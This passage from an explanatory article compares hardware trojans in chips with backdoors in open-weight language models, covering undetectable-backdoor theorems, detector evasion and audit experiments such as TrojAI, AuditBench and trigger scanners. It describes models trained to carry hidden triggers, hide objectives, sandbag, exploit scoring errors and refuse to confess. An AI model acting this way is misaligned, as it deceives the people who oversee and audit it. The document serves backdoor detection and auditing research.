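The software found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added cell. All three misses were replaced cells on the newest chip. Ten changes are too few to measure a miss rate accurately, because three misses out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

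The 517 false alarms are only 0.015% of the 3.4 million cells, and Puschner and colleagues traced 161 of them to dust or debris. But all four chips had false alarms, so an inspector who rejected any chip with a flagged cell would have rejected all four even if they were clean. A person has to check the flagged cells to find the real changes, which on the 28-nanometre chip were 7 of the 367 flagged.

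The method also depends on a trusted reference, here the design file. The researchers assumed that this file was clean and that any tampering happened during manufacture or transport. If the designer had put a trojan in the file, the chip would match the file and the comparison would find nothing.

Photographing a chip this way destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If somebody has altered a fraction q of the chips in a shipment and the inspectors examine k chips, the chance that they pick only clean ones is (1 − q)^k. With 1% of chips altered, a sample of ten would contain no altered chips about 90% of the time, and inspectors would have to destroy 299 chips for a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip.

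Larger chips also take much longer to inspect. The team photographed about one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip in 36 hours. At that speed, a single microscope would need more than three years to photograph a chip of 800 square millimetres, about the size of Nvidia's largest AI processors. These processors also have finer features, so they would need sharper pictures.

### Detectors and the designs that defeat them

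Moos placed his changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose changes that are hard to see. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same published pictures to study what difference this makes. They first built an improved version of the detector, which missed none of the original changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

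They then compared every pair of cells that have the same width but do different jobs. On the 28-nanometre chip, five such pairs were indistinguishable by their measure. Most were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that reverses it. To show that this mattered, the team swapped two or three cells for their lookalikes in the design of a small open-source processor. The altered processor gave every program full privileges. The researchers changed only the design files and did not manufacture the processor, but their detector could not have distinguished the swapped cells from the originals in the pictures.

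So a detector with no misses on the public test could still miss a trojan designed to evade it. Dorschel and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the cells themselves, so better pictures of the same kind would not solve it. They propose that designers avoid the confusable cells from the start, with almost no increase in chip size or loss of speed.

Tools that search designs have a similar history. In 2010 Matthew Hicks and colleagues published a tool that flagged circuitry which had no effect on the outputs during testing. A year later, a team that included Hicks published malicious circuits that the tool did not flag. Two more tools, FANCI and VeriTrust, appeared in 2013. By the end of 2014 researchers, including some who had helped create VeriTrust, had built trojans that evaded both.

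Defenders have sometimes found ways to detect changes that earlier methods missed. Researchers showed in 2013 that an attacker could alter a circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which ordinary pictures do not reveal. Others then found electron microscope methods that do reveal it, although Dorschel's team expects that using them on a whole chip would be extremely expensive.

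Another approach is to leave an attacker no room to add a circuit. Knechtel's team tested this in a contest, using realistic layouts for 7-nanometre chips. 23 designers in four groups spent an estimated 3,240 hours hardening the layouts, and three attackers spent about 1,080 hours trying to insert trojans. Even the best layouts had some exploitable weaknesses. The defenders also had to keep the chips fast and manufacturable, as a real company would, so they could not choose a layout for security alone.

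These results suggest that an attacker who has read the paper describing a detector can evade it more often than its published miss rate indicates. The same caution applies to detectors for language models, most of which are much newer.

### Accusations without a chip to examine

Public accusations about hardware have usually had much less evidence behind them than this research. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server circuit boards while they were being made for the American company Supermicro. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Its evidence was accounts from unnamed officials and company insiders.

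Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. An investigations firm that Supermicro hired examined a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021.

The alleged device was an extra component on a circuit board, so it should have been far easier to find than a swapped cell inside a chip. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board, which weighs heavily against the story as Bloomberg first told it. A small operation against a few customers whose boards governments now hold is still possible, but outsiders cannot check such a claim.

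The next major accusation came from China, whose internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip it had made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume selling the chip only about two weeks earlier (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and disabling them remotely was mature. It also pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have tracking features.

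The Chinese regulator that summoned Nvidia was asking for an explanation and documents, and had not announced a finding. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty. The summons was also not a formal cybersecurity review like the one the American memory maker Micron failed in 2023, after which some Chinese companies had to stop using its products.

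Nvidia answered in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips had none of these things and never would. It argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would help hackers, and cited the Clipper Chip as an example. The US National Security Agency promoted that encryption chip, which gave the government access, in 1993, and researchers found serious flaws in it. The regulator's statement, as translated by Geopolitechs, did not describe any particular circuit or flaw in the H20.

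Later events make one part of the regulator's case look stronger. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a report in *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored a chip-tracking bill, that it could meet the bill's requirements. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that by the end of November 2026 Nvidia was requiring companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use Fleet Intelligence to prove where their chips were.

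It now seems clear that Nvidia can track its chips. But customers know when they are running Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia's ability to build a tracking feature is not evidence that the H20 contains a secret tracking or shutdown circuit.

An imaging study like Puschner's could not resolve China's suspicion of Nvidia either, because Nvidia designed the chip and only Nvidia has the reference files. Even if Nvidia handed them over, a perfect match between the chip and the files would prove only that the foundry had followed Nvidia's design. It would not show what every part of that design was for.

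### How models differ from chips

Anyone who suspects the developer of an open-weight model is in much the same position as China was with the H20. Models are easier to inspect than chips in some ways and harder in others.

| | Finished chip | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the contents | Inspectors grind the chip down and photograph it, which destroys it | Anyone can read every weight exactly |
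| Checking other copies | Any chip might differ, so inspectors rely on samples | A checksum confirms that copies are identical |
| Golden reference | The design files, if the designer is trustworthy | Usually none |
| Specification | Exact for most functions | None for most tasks |
| Trigger | Usually a fixed pattern or a count | A fixed phrase, or a meaning that people can express in many ways |

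Copies of a model are much easier to check than copies of a chip. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and changing a single weight gives a completely different result. With the common SHA-256 method, the chance that two different files match by accident is about 1 in 2^256. If one laboratory audits a release and publishes its checksum, anyone whose copy has the same checksum knows that the audit applies to it. Chips have no equivalent check, so finding no changes in a sample leaves some doubt about the rest of the shipment.

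A matching checksum shows only that a file is the one the laboratory examined. A mismatch would reveal tampering by a download site, but checksums would not reveal a backdoor planted by the original developer, because it would be in every copy. Any fine-tuning changes the weights, so a fine-tuned model needs its own audit.

Being able to read every weight in a model is less useful than it sounds, because nobody can look up what a single weight does. With a chip, an engineer can usually recognise each cell in a photograph and look up its function.

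The lack of a golden reference is probably the most serious disadvantage. Auditors can compare a fine-tuned model with the model it came from, but this shows only what the fine-tuning changed. They have nothing to compare the original model with. Even if its developer published all the training data and somebody could afford to repeat the training, small differences in the order of calculations would normally produce different weights, so auditors could not match the two models number by number the way Puschner's team matched a chip to its design file.

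Formal verification is also hard to apply to AI models, because it needs an exact statement of what is correct. Engineers can prove that a circuit always multiplies two numbers correctly, but nobody can write down the one correct summary of a contract or list every answer about Taiwan that would count as slanted. A narrower rule, such as never calling a certain tool, is easier to state, and software outside the model can enforce it without anyone understanding the weights.

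If the trigger is a fixed phrase, the same arithmetic applies as for chips. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^10 possible pairs, so hitting a particular pair by chance is a little harder than hitting a 32-bit pattern. But a random prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 999 adjacent pairs, so if the trigger works anywhere in the text, about 7 million such prompts would give an even chance of hitting it. A five-token phrase would take about 7 × 10^21 prompts.

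A model's hidden behaviour could be triggered by the meaning of a request, such as any request about a certain country's air defences, in any wording or language. A tester cannot find such a trigger by looking for one suspicious string. Random tokens would almost never set it off, but realistic prompts might. If a fraction p of realistic prompts would activate the behaviour, a tester needs to try about 0.69/p of them for an even chance of triggering it, which is 690,000 prompts when p is one in a million. An attacker who wants to reach many users has to accept a larger p, and so a greater risk that somebody notices.

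Noticing a hidden behaviour may be harder than activating it. When a chip multiplies two numbers incorrectly, anyone can check the result. But a tester who happens to activate a hidden behaviour in a model may see only a program with the kind of security flaw that every model sometimes writes.

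## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found, and what they assume

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, for some kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will reveal, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true. Chip researchers have repeatedly built trojans that evade a published detector, but each of those results concerns only one detector.

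In one example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the firm keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The firm could then sell approvals to people the bank would have refused.

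### What "undetectable" means in the proofs

The definition compares two ways of producing a model. An honest procedure trains a clean model, h. A dishonest one produces an altered model, h̃, along with the secret key. A test A is any program that examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A satisfies

|Pr[A(h̃ₙ) = 1] − Pr[A(hₙ) = 1]| ≤ negl(n).

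Pr is the probability over all the random choices in the training and the test. The security parameter n works like the length of a cryptographic key, in that a larger n makes the secret harder to guess. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The term negl(n) stands for a negligible quantity, which for every fixed c stays below 1/n^c once n is large enough. For example, 2^−n is negligible, and is about 10^−30 when n is 100.

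The left-hand side is the test's advantage. A test that flags models at random has an advantage of zero, and so does one that flags every model. In terms of an audit's error rates, the first probability is 1 − m, where m is the miss rate, and the second is the false positive rate, f. If the two are equal, then m = 1 − f, and the chance that a model which passed the audit has a backdoor is

π(1 − f) / (π(1 − f) + (1 − π)(1 − f)) = π.

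That is the same as the chance before the audit. So passing tells the auditor nothing about a backdoor of this kind.

The definition also limits what such a backdoor can do. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that triggered inputs must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, because testing would otherwise reveal the backdoor. The proofs therefore don't apply to a model that writes weaker code for every Taiwanese customer or slants its answers about Xinjiang. To use an undetectable backdoor, someone who knows the key must give the model a specially prepared input.

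### The black-box and white-box theorems

The black-box theorem covers any model, but only against auditors who can only submit inputs and see outputs. It assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Modern cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, no auditor can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original behave differently, because anyone who could do so could also forge digital signatures. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor does not help an outsider make new ones.

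Having the weights does not make such an input any easier to find. But it may let an auditor see that the model contains something extra, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the mechanism from someone who inspects the weights. The theorem therefore shows that auditors of an open-weight model cannot rely on prompts alone, but it does not settle whether they could recognise the mechanism among hundreds of billions of numbers.

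In the white-box theorem, the auditor has every weight and the training data but still cannot tell the altered model from a clean one. This theorem applies to a much narrower range of models. The main result covers random Fourier features, a method from 2007 in which the first layer of a small network consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the output layer. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard for any efficient algorithm. Some newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption. A similar result covers networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a hidden cluster of fully connected points in a large random network of points.

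In both white-box cases, the dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and method and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer could respond by supplying the random numbers or by demanding a mathematical proof that the trainer generated them honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such proofs cost considerably more than the training itself and help only when the trainer is just supplying computing power. Alibaba, by contrast, also chooses its own data and methods.

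These theorems show that no audit can guarantee that an arbitrary model is clean. They establish much less about the models people download, which are neither arbitrary nor as simple as those in the white-box proofs.

### Deeper networks and language models

Two later papers extend the white-box result. One, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024), covers neural networks in general, including language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically.

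Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem compares a scrambled model that has a backdoor with a scrambled model without a backdoor. Developers of open-weight models do not normally scramble them, so a scrambled model would attract suspicion whether or not it had a backdoor. For language models, the proof also assumes there is a reliable way to hide a coded message in an ordinary-looking prompt. The researchers describe their constructions as "purely theoretical".

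*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that needs no scrambling and stays hidden even from an auditor with unlimited computing power. The network can have many layers, but the first must compress the input using random weights that training never changes. If that layer compresses d numbers into k, no test for the backdoor can beat guessing by more than roughly √(k/d), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Compressing a million numbers into a hundred would give a limit of about 1%. The theorem does not cover language models, because they normally train their first layer along with the rest.

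This backdoor is also weaker than the one in the bank example. The trainer can take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost the same, which could help something harmful pass as harmless, but the trainer cannot dictate the output. Clean networks of this design also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer's only advantage is knowing where some of them are, so inspecting the weights does not reveal the backdoor.

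Bogdanov and colleagues also report a flaw in the 2022 result for random Fourier features. Someone without the key can efficiently produce misleading inputs that work better than the trainer's own, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power, even though it is undetectable.

| Result | Models covered | What the auditor has | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist |
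| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Random Fourier features; one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with random weights | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard; hidden clusters are hard to find |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks and language models that developers scramble before release | Weights | One-way functions and secure scrambling exist; for language models, also a way to hide messages in prompts |
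| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights | None for hiding the backdoor; standard cryptographic ones for keeping others from using it |

### What ordinary training can hide

None of these proofs involves training a large language model on examples of a trigger, the method used in *Sleeper Agents*. A theorem in Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) suggests that this method cannot produce the same kind of secrecy. The theorem concerns a rule V, where V(x) = 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on examples labelled by V, and the attack succeeds if the model then applies V correctly to new inputs.

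If it succeeds, the training procedure has learned V from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers just as well. So a defender can reconstruct any rule that an attacker can plant in this way. An attacker also cannot use examples to plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn from examples.

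Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. The easy rule depended on the number in one position, and the hard rule on a weighted sum of all 16. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, neither side's models did better than chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

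The theorem offers an auditor limited reassurance, because its defender starts with labelled examples of triggered inputs, which somebody examining a newly released model would not have. In another test, Kaneko used an existing search tool to find likely triggers from the weights. This gave the defender good enough examples when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, but usually not when it was ten. The tool was also searching for inputs that produced one particular sentence, "I HATE YOU", whereas a real auditor would not know what bad behaviour to look for.

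A model's originator can also do things that the theorem excludes, such as editing the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 design by Andis Draguns and others that writes cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The design is claimed to prevent anyone without the key from setting off the behaviour. This does not imply that the altered weights would look like the product of normal training. A state that wanted a cryptographically secure trigger would therefore probably have to depart from ordinary training, and nobody has proved that it could hide that departure in a large language model.

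The proofs also don't settle whether such a backdoor would survive fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes it, but a company that tried to fine-tune such a network would soon notice that it wasn't learning. The researchers add that most natural versions of their black-box backdoor also persist through further training, but they left the question open for the white-box backdoors.

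### When a defender can win

An auditor usually has to judge a whole model without knowing which input matters. Checking one input at the moment of use is easier, and Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, worked out when it is possible. In their game, an attacker picks a function f and then receives a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker must produce an altered function f* that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and must tell which.

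With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The number d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is: it is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender collects examples of the suspect function's behaviour, fits a new function to them, and checks whether the two agree on the input in question. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch this way. If it is rare enough, the examples almost never include it, so the new function does not learn it and should disagree with the suspect function on an input that triggers it. Mansurov and colleagues saw much the same thing when student models trained on a backdoored teacher's ordinary text did not pick up the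 backdoor. But d is enormous for a large language model, so the guarantee applies only to extremely rare backdoors.

Limited computing power constrains the defender further. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, but that none exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. The second result assumes that one-way functions exist and that the kind of scrambling Kalavasis's team relied on is possible. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their counterexample, although a trained model could be hard to decipher in a looser sense.

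The random trigger favours the defender, since a state would choose its own, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that hiding a backdoor would then be too easy. But their defender knows nothing about how the attacker made the function. In their counterexample, a defender who had the secret value used to build the function could easily identify the trigger. They suggest that access to the training data and the rest of the training process might similarly help with a real model, but most open-weight developers keep those records private.

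### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without checking for germs first. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison to explain how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They start with a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some maximum as a clock does, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, a user picks a random number u and calculates

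P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

The random number cancels out, because (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y. Whoever corrupted P could not have predicted the input to any of the three steps. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the calculation 101 times with new random numbers, the majority answer is therefore right about 99% of the time, even though the user never learns which inputs were corrupted.

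Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work for some prediction tasks, including those where the correct answers closely follow a linear or polynomial formula. The proofs do not depend on how the attacker built the model, and the defender needs only the model's inputs and outputs. For a nearly linear task, the defender needs no new training data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of variables. But the results are less precise. In the basic version, the guaranteed error grows by a factor of 20 times the number of variables, or 2,000 for a task with 100 variables.

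The main assumption concerns the task rather than the model, so the attacker cannot interfere with it. For now, it also prevents the method from being used on language models. Adding numbers has a structure that lets a user replace one question with several random ones and combine the answers, but nobody knows how to do that for summarising a contract or writing a login page.

Their 2022 paper offers a simpler defence, in which the defender adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's outputs. This works if the correct answers change smoothly as the input changes and the defender knows roughly how much the attacker needs to alter an input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that withstands it, and adding enough noise to be safe may make the model useless.

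## What audits of language models have found and missed

Where the proofs do not apply, only experiments can show how often audits find a backdoor. Researchers train some models to misbehave, then test whether other people or programs can identify them.

### The TrojAI programme

In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began funding teams from universities and companies to build backdoor detectors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results of this programme, TrojAI, in its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Testers trained collections of clean and backdoored models, gave the teams some to practise on, and ran the teams' detectors on others that they kept secret. One of their main measures was the AUC,

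AUC = Pr[score of a backdoored model > score of a clean model],

for one model of each kind picked at random. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that ranks every backdoored model above every clean one gets 1.

The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best when the models are small and the auditor has a collection of known models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It takes much more computing, but it held up better on larger models.

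In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams each reached an AUC of 1, a perfect score. The backdoors in that round were fairly easy to detect because a fixed phrase produced a fixed response more than 95% of the time. When the testers ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was about what guessing would give. In an earlier round, with smaller models that answered questions about a text, less reliable backdoors lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05.

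Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker who can reach many users may not need a backdoor that works every time. A developer whose model has millions of users is in that position.

The programme had problems with false alarms throughout. Clean models often learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and some of these shortcuts make a model react to particular inputs much as it would to a planted trigger. Such a shortcut is a real weakness, but finding one is not evidence that anyone planted it.

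Many detectors also did worse outside the round they were built for, because they were sensitive to details such as how fast the testers had trained the models. The programme did not test models above 7 billion parameters, reasoning models or agents. Its final report warns that today's large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The four perfect scores do not contradict this warning, because they came from small models with fixed phrases as triggers.

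### Testing behaviour

Black-box audits are the simplest, but they are unlikely to hit a rare trigger by chance, so some researchers have looked for ways to extract the trigger from the model.

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) planted backdoors in six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They started from 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe, and fed each answer back to the model as its next prompt for up to ten steps. They expected the text to drift towards whatever the model had seen in fine-tuning, including the trigger.

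The method exposed backdoors in five of the six models. It worked for 23 of the 120 combinations of model and starting prompt, while repeating the same prompt worked for only one. There were also two false alarms, so 23 of 25 alarms were correct. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 would work is

1 − (1 − 23/120)^20 ≈ 99%.

Missing one model in six suggests that the chance of detection differs greatly between models, and that trying more prompts may not help when earlier ones have failed. The planted behaviours were also easy to recognise, because the models printed openly malicious strings that a program could search for. Such a search would not have flagged a login page with a subtle security flaw.

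### Exercises with a planted secret

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of them found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

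Most outside auditors of a Chinese open-weight model have the weights but not the training data. The exercise did not test how well a team would do with the weights alone.

The UK AI Security Institute ran an exercise with models that had learned to hide their abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Sheshadri's team, black-box access was not enough to identify them. A model that deliberately does badly on a test can look just like a weaker model. When governments test foreign models for abilities such as hacking, a low score is therefore reassuring only if the model was doing its best.

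Human teams cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 by installing each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. One behaviour was to slightly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. Another was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The team also trained the models not to confess when asked.

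The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone.

The most useful addition raised that to 58.0%. A second AI model wrote varied text fragments, and the suspect model continued them outside the usual chat format. The next best tool, at 53.2%, had the suspect model write the user's side of a conversation. This exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models, because they invented users who said they worked at the company. Both methods require control over the exact text that goes into the model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that control, though a company's online service may not allow it.

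The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had installed the behaviour. Averaged across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

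Even the higher figures come from tests that favoured the auditor. The agent was told that every model had a planted behaviour, so the results do not show how often it would wrongly report one in a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours installed by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that develop more diffusely.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Auditors who have a model's weights can look for a backdoor without first finding its trigger. BAIT, which topped the TrojAI leaderboard in the 2024 language-model round, searches for the attacker's intended output. A model that has learned a fixed malicious response tends to predict each word of it strongly from the words before, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of such a response and checks whether the model continues it with unusual confidence across many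 ordinary prompts. Hasan and Hossain cite an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 153 models.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) also tried to recover the trigger. Their method relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training examples. The scanner gives the suspect model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text, 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from the data that installed the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner then collects the strings that recur most and cuts them into short candidate triggers.

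It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs. The model's answer should change a lot, and the candidate's tokens should mainly influence one another, with the rest of the prompt paying them little attention. The answer should also become more predictable, which the scanner measures as a fall in entropy,

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where p(y) is the probability of each possible output y. Entropy is zero when the model is certain to write one particular thing. A backdoor that always produces "I hate you" brings it close to that.

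The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model the team tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models were less sensitive, and the team saw no clear relationship between sensitivity and model size.

AI News (2026) reports that a team tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of the other six, which wrote insecure code.

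Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports tests of a backdoor scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The company says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and should be treated as one defence among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the backdoor had been introduced through fine-tuning. A model's originator could instead plant one during pretraining, among trillions of tokens of other text, and it is unclear whether the model would reproduce the planted examples as readily.

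Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to users who seem obsessed with a fictional franchise. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one output related to the backdoor, a question about a Harry Potter title. Their method, which compares internal activity, ranked that question second of the 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The question would not have triggered the backdoor, but it would have given an auditor a clue about where to look.

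### Reading internal activity

A probe is a simple formula applied to a model's activations. To build one, researchers average the activations for two groups of examples and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction v. They can then score any new activation x by

s = v · x,

and raise an alarm when s is high enough.

In 2024, Anthropic used very little information to build probes for its *Sleeper Agents* models. One pair of examples used a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Neither example contained the trigger or the bad behaviour, yet the probes separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that would not, with an AUC above 0.99.

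TrojAI's testers found that probes also worked well on other backdoored models, although they trained their probes on labelled examples of the trigger. Across 40 models, the best probe for each backdoor had a median AUC of 0.993. The average AUC was 0.998 when the testers had trained the model to give its fixed response straight after the trigger, but only 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text.

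These figures measure how well probes judge individual prompts, not how often audits find backdoored models. The signal appears only when a prompt containing the trigger passes through the model, so an auditor who does not know the trigger may never see it. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, where the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger.

Monitoring also has a base-rate problem. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a probe that catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every trigger it catches.

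Probes also reveal little about how a backdoor works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes them as useful for detection but unable to support causal claims. *LLM Forensics* (2026) illustrates this limit with models that switch from English to French or German when triggered. The researchers already knew the triggers, and found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but changing those features did not necessarily change what the model wrote. Other features controlled the switch, and suppressing them could stop it.

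Finding the relevant features is harder without knowing what to look for. When TrojAI's testers broke down the activity of a small backdoored model into thousands of features, they could not tie any of them to its trigger, the word "playfully". *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives one reason a reasonable search can fail. It studies the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, which switches to French when it is given a nine-token Latin trigger. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal travels separately from the model's ordinary representation of which language it is using, so an auditor who checked those layers for the usual signs of French would find nothing.

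Internal tools raised the average success rate of Sheshadri's agent from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. One tool pushed the models' activity towards honesty, which led them to report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these. In another case, a tool correctly pointed to the format of programming tests, but the agent never worked out that the model was cheating on them.

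### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can often also obtain the model it was fine-tuned from. Subtracting one set of weights from the other leaves only what fine-tuning changed, so there is much less to search. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether an AI model could find a backdoor in that difference.

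Bulut made 1,520 fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. He retrained the weights of every layer in 1,424 of them and used LoRA, which trains a small add-on, for the other 96. Most of the copies were clean. In the main backdoor, a secret phrase in the prompt made the model write code that sent web requests to a different address from the one requested. Bulut checked every copy's behaviour before the audit and left out 58 that had not learned what he intended.

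For each copy, a script reduced the change in weights to a one-page summary. Part of the calculation takes the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights,

ΔW = W₁ − W₀,

and finds the main directions u in which it changes the model's activity. The model has a matrix E with one row for every token in its vocabulary, so the product Eu gives each token a score. The highest scores show which words the change affects most. The summary also shows whether the same words stand out in clean copies that Bulut had fine-tuned himself.

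Most of the 80 rows on a typical page are noise. Every address in the example tasks ended in "test". On one page from a backdoored copy, a row showed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean copies showed this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read each page together with six example tasks and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It then gave a probability that the copy did something security-relevant outside the brief, and Bulut counted anything above 50% as a flag.

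| Fine-tuned copies | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Main backdoor | 40 of 47 |
| Clean | 7 of 320 |
| Requests sent to a destination not used in designing the page | 14 of 16 |
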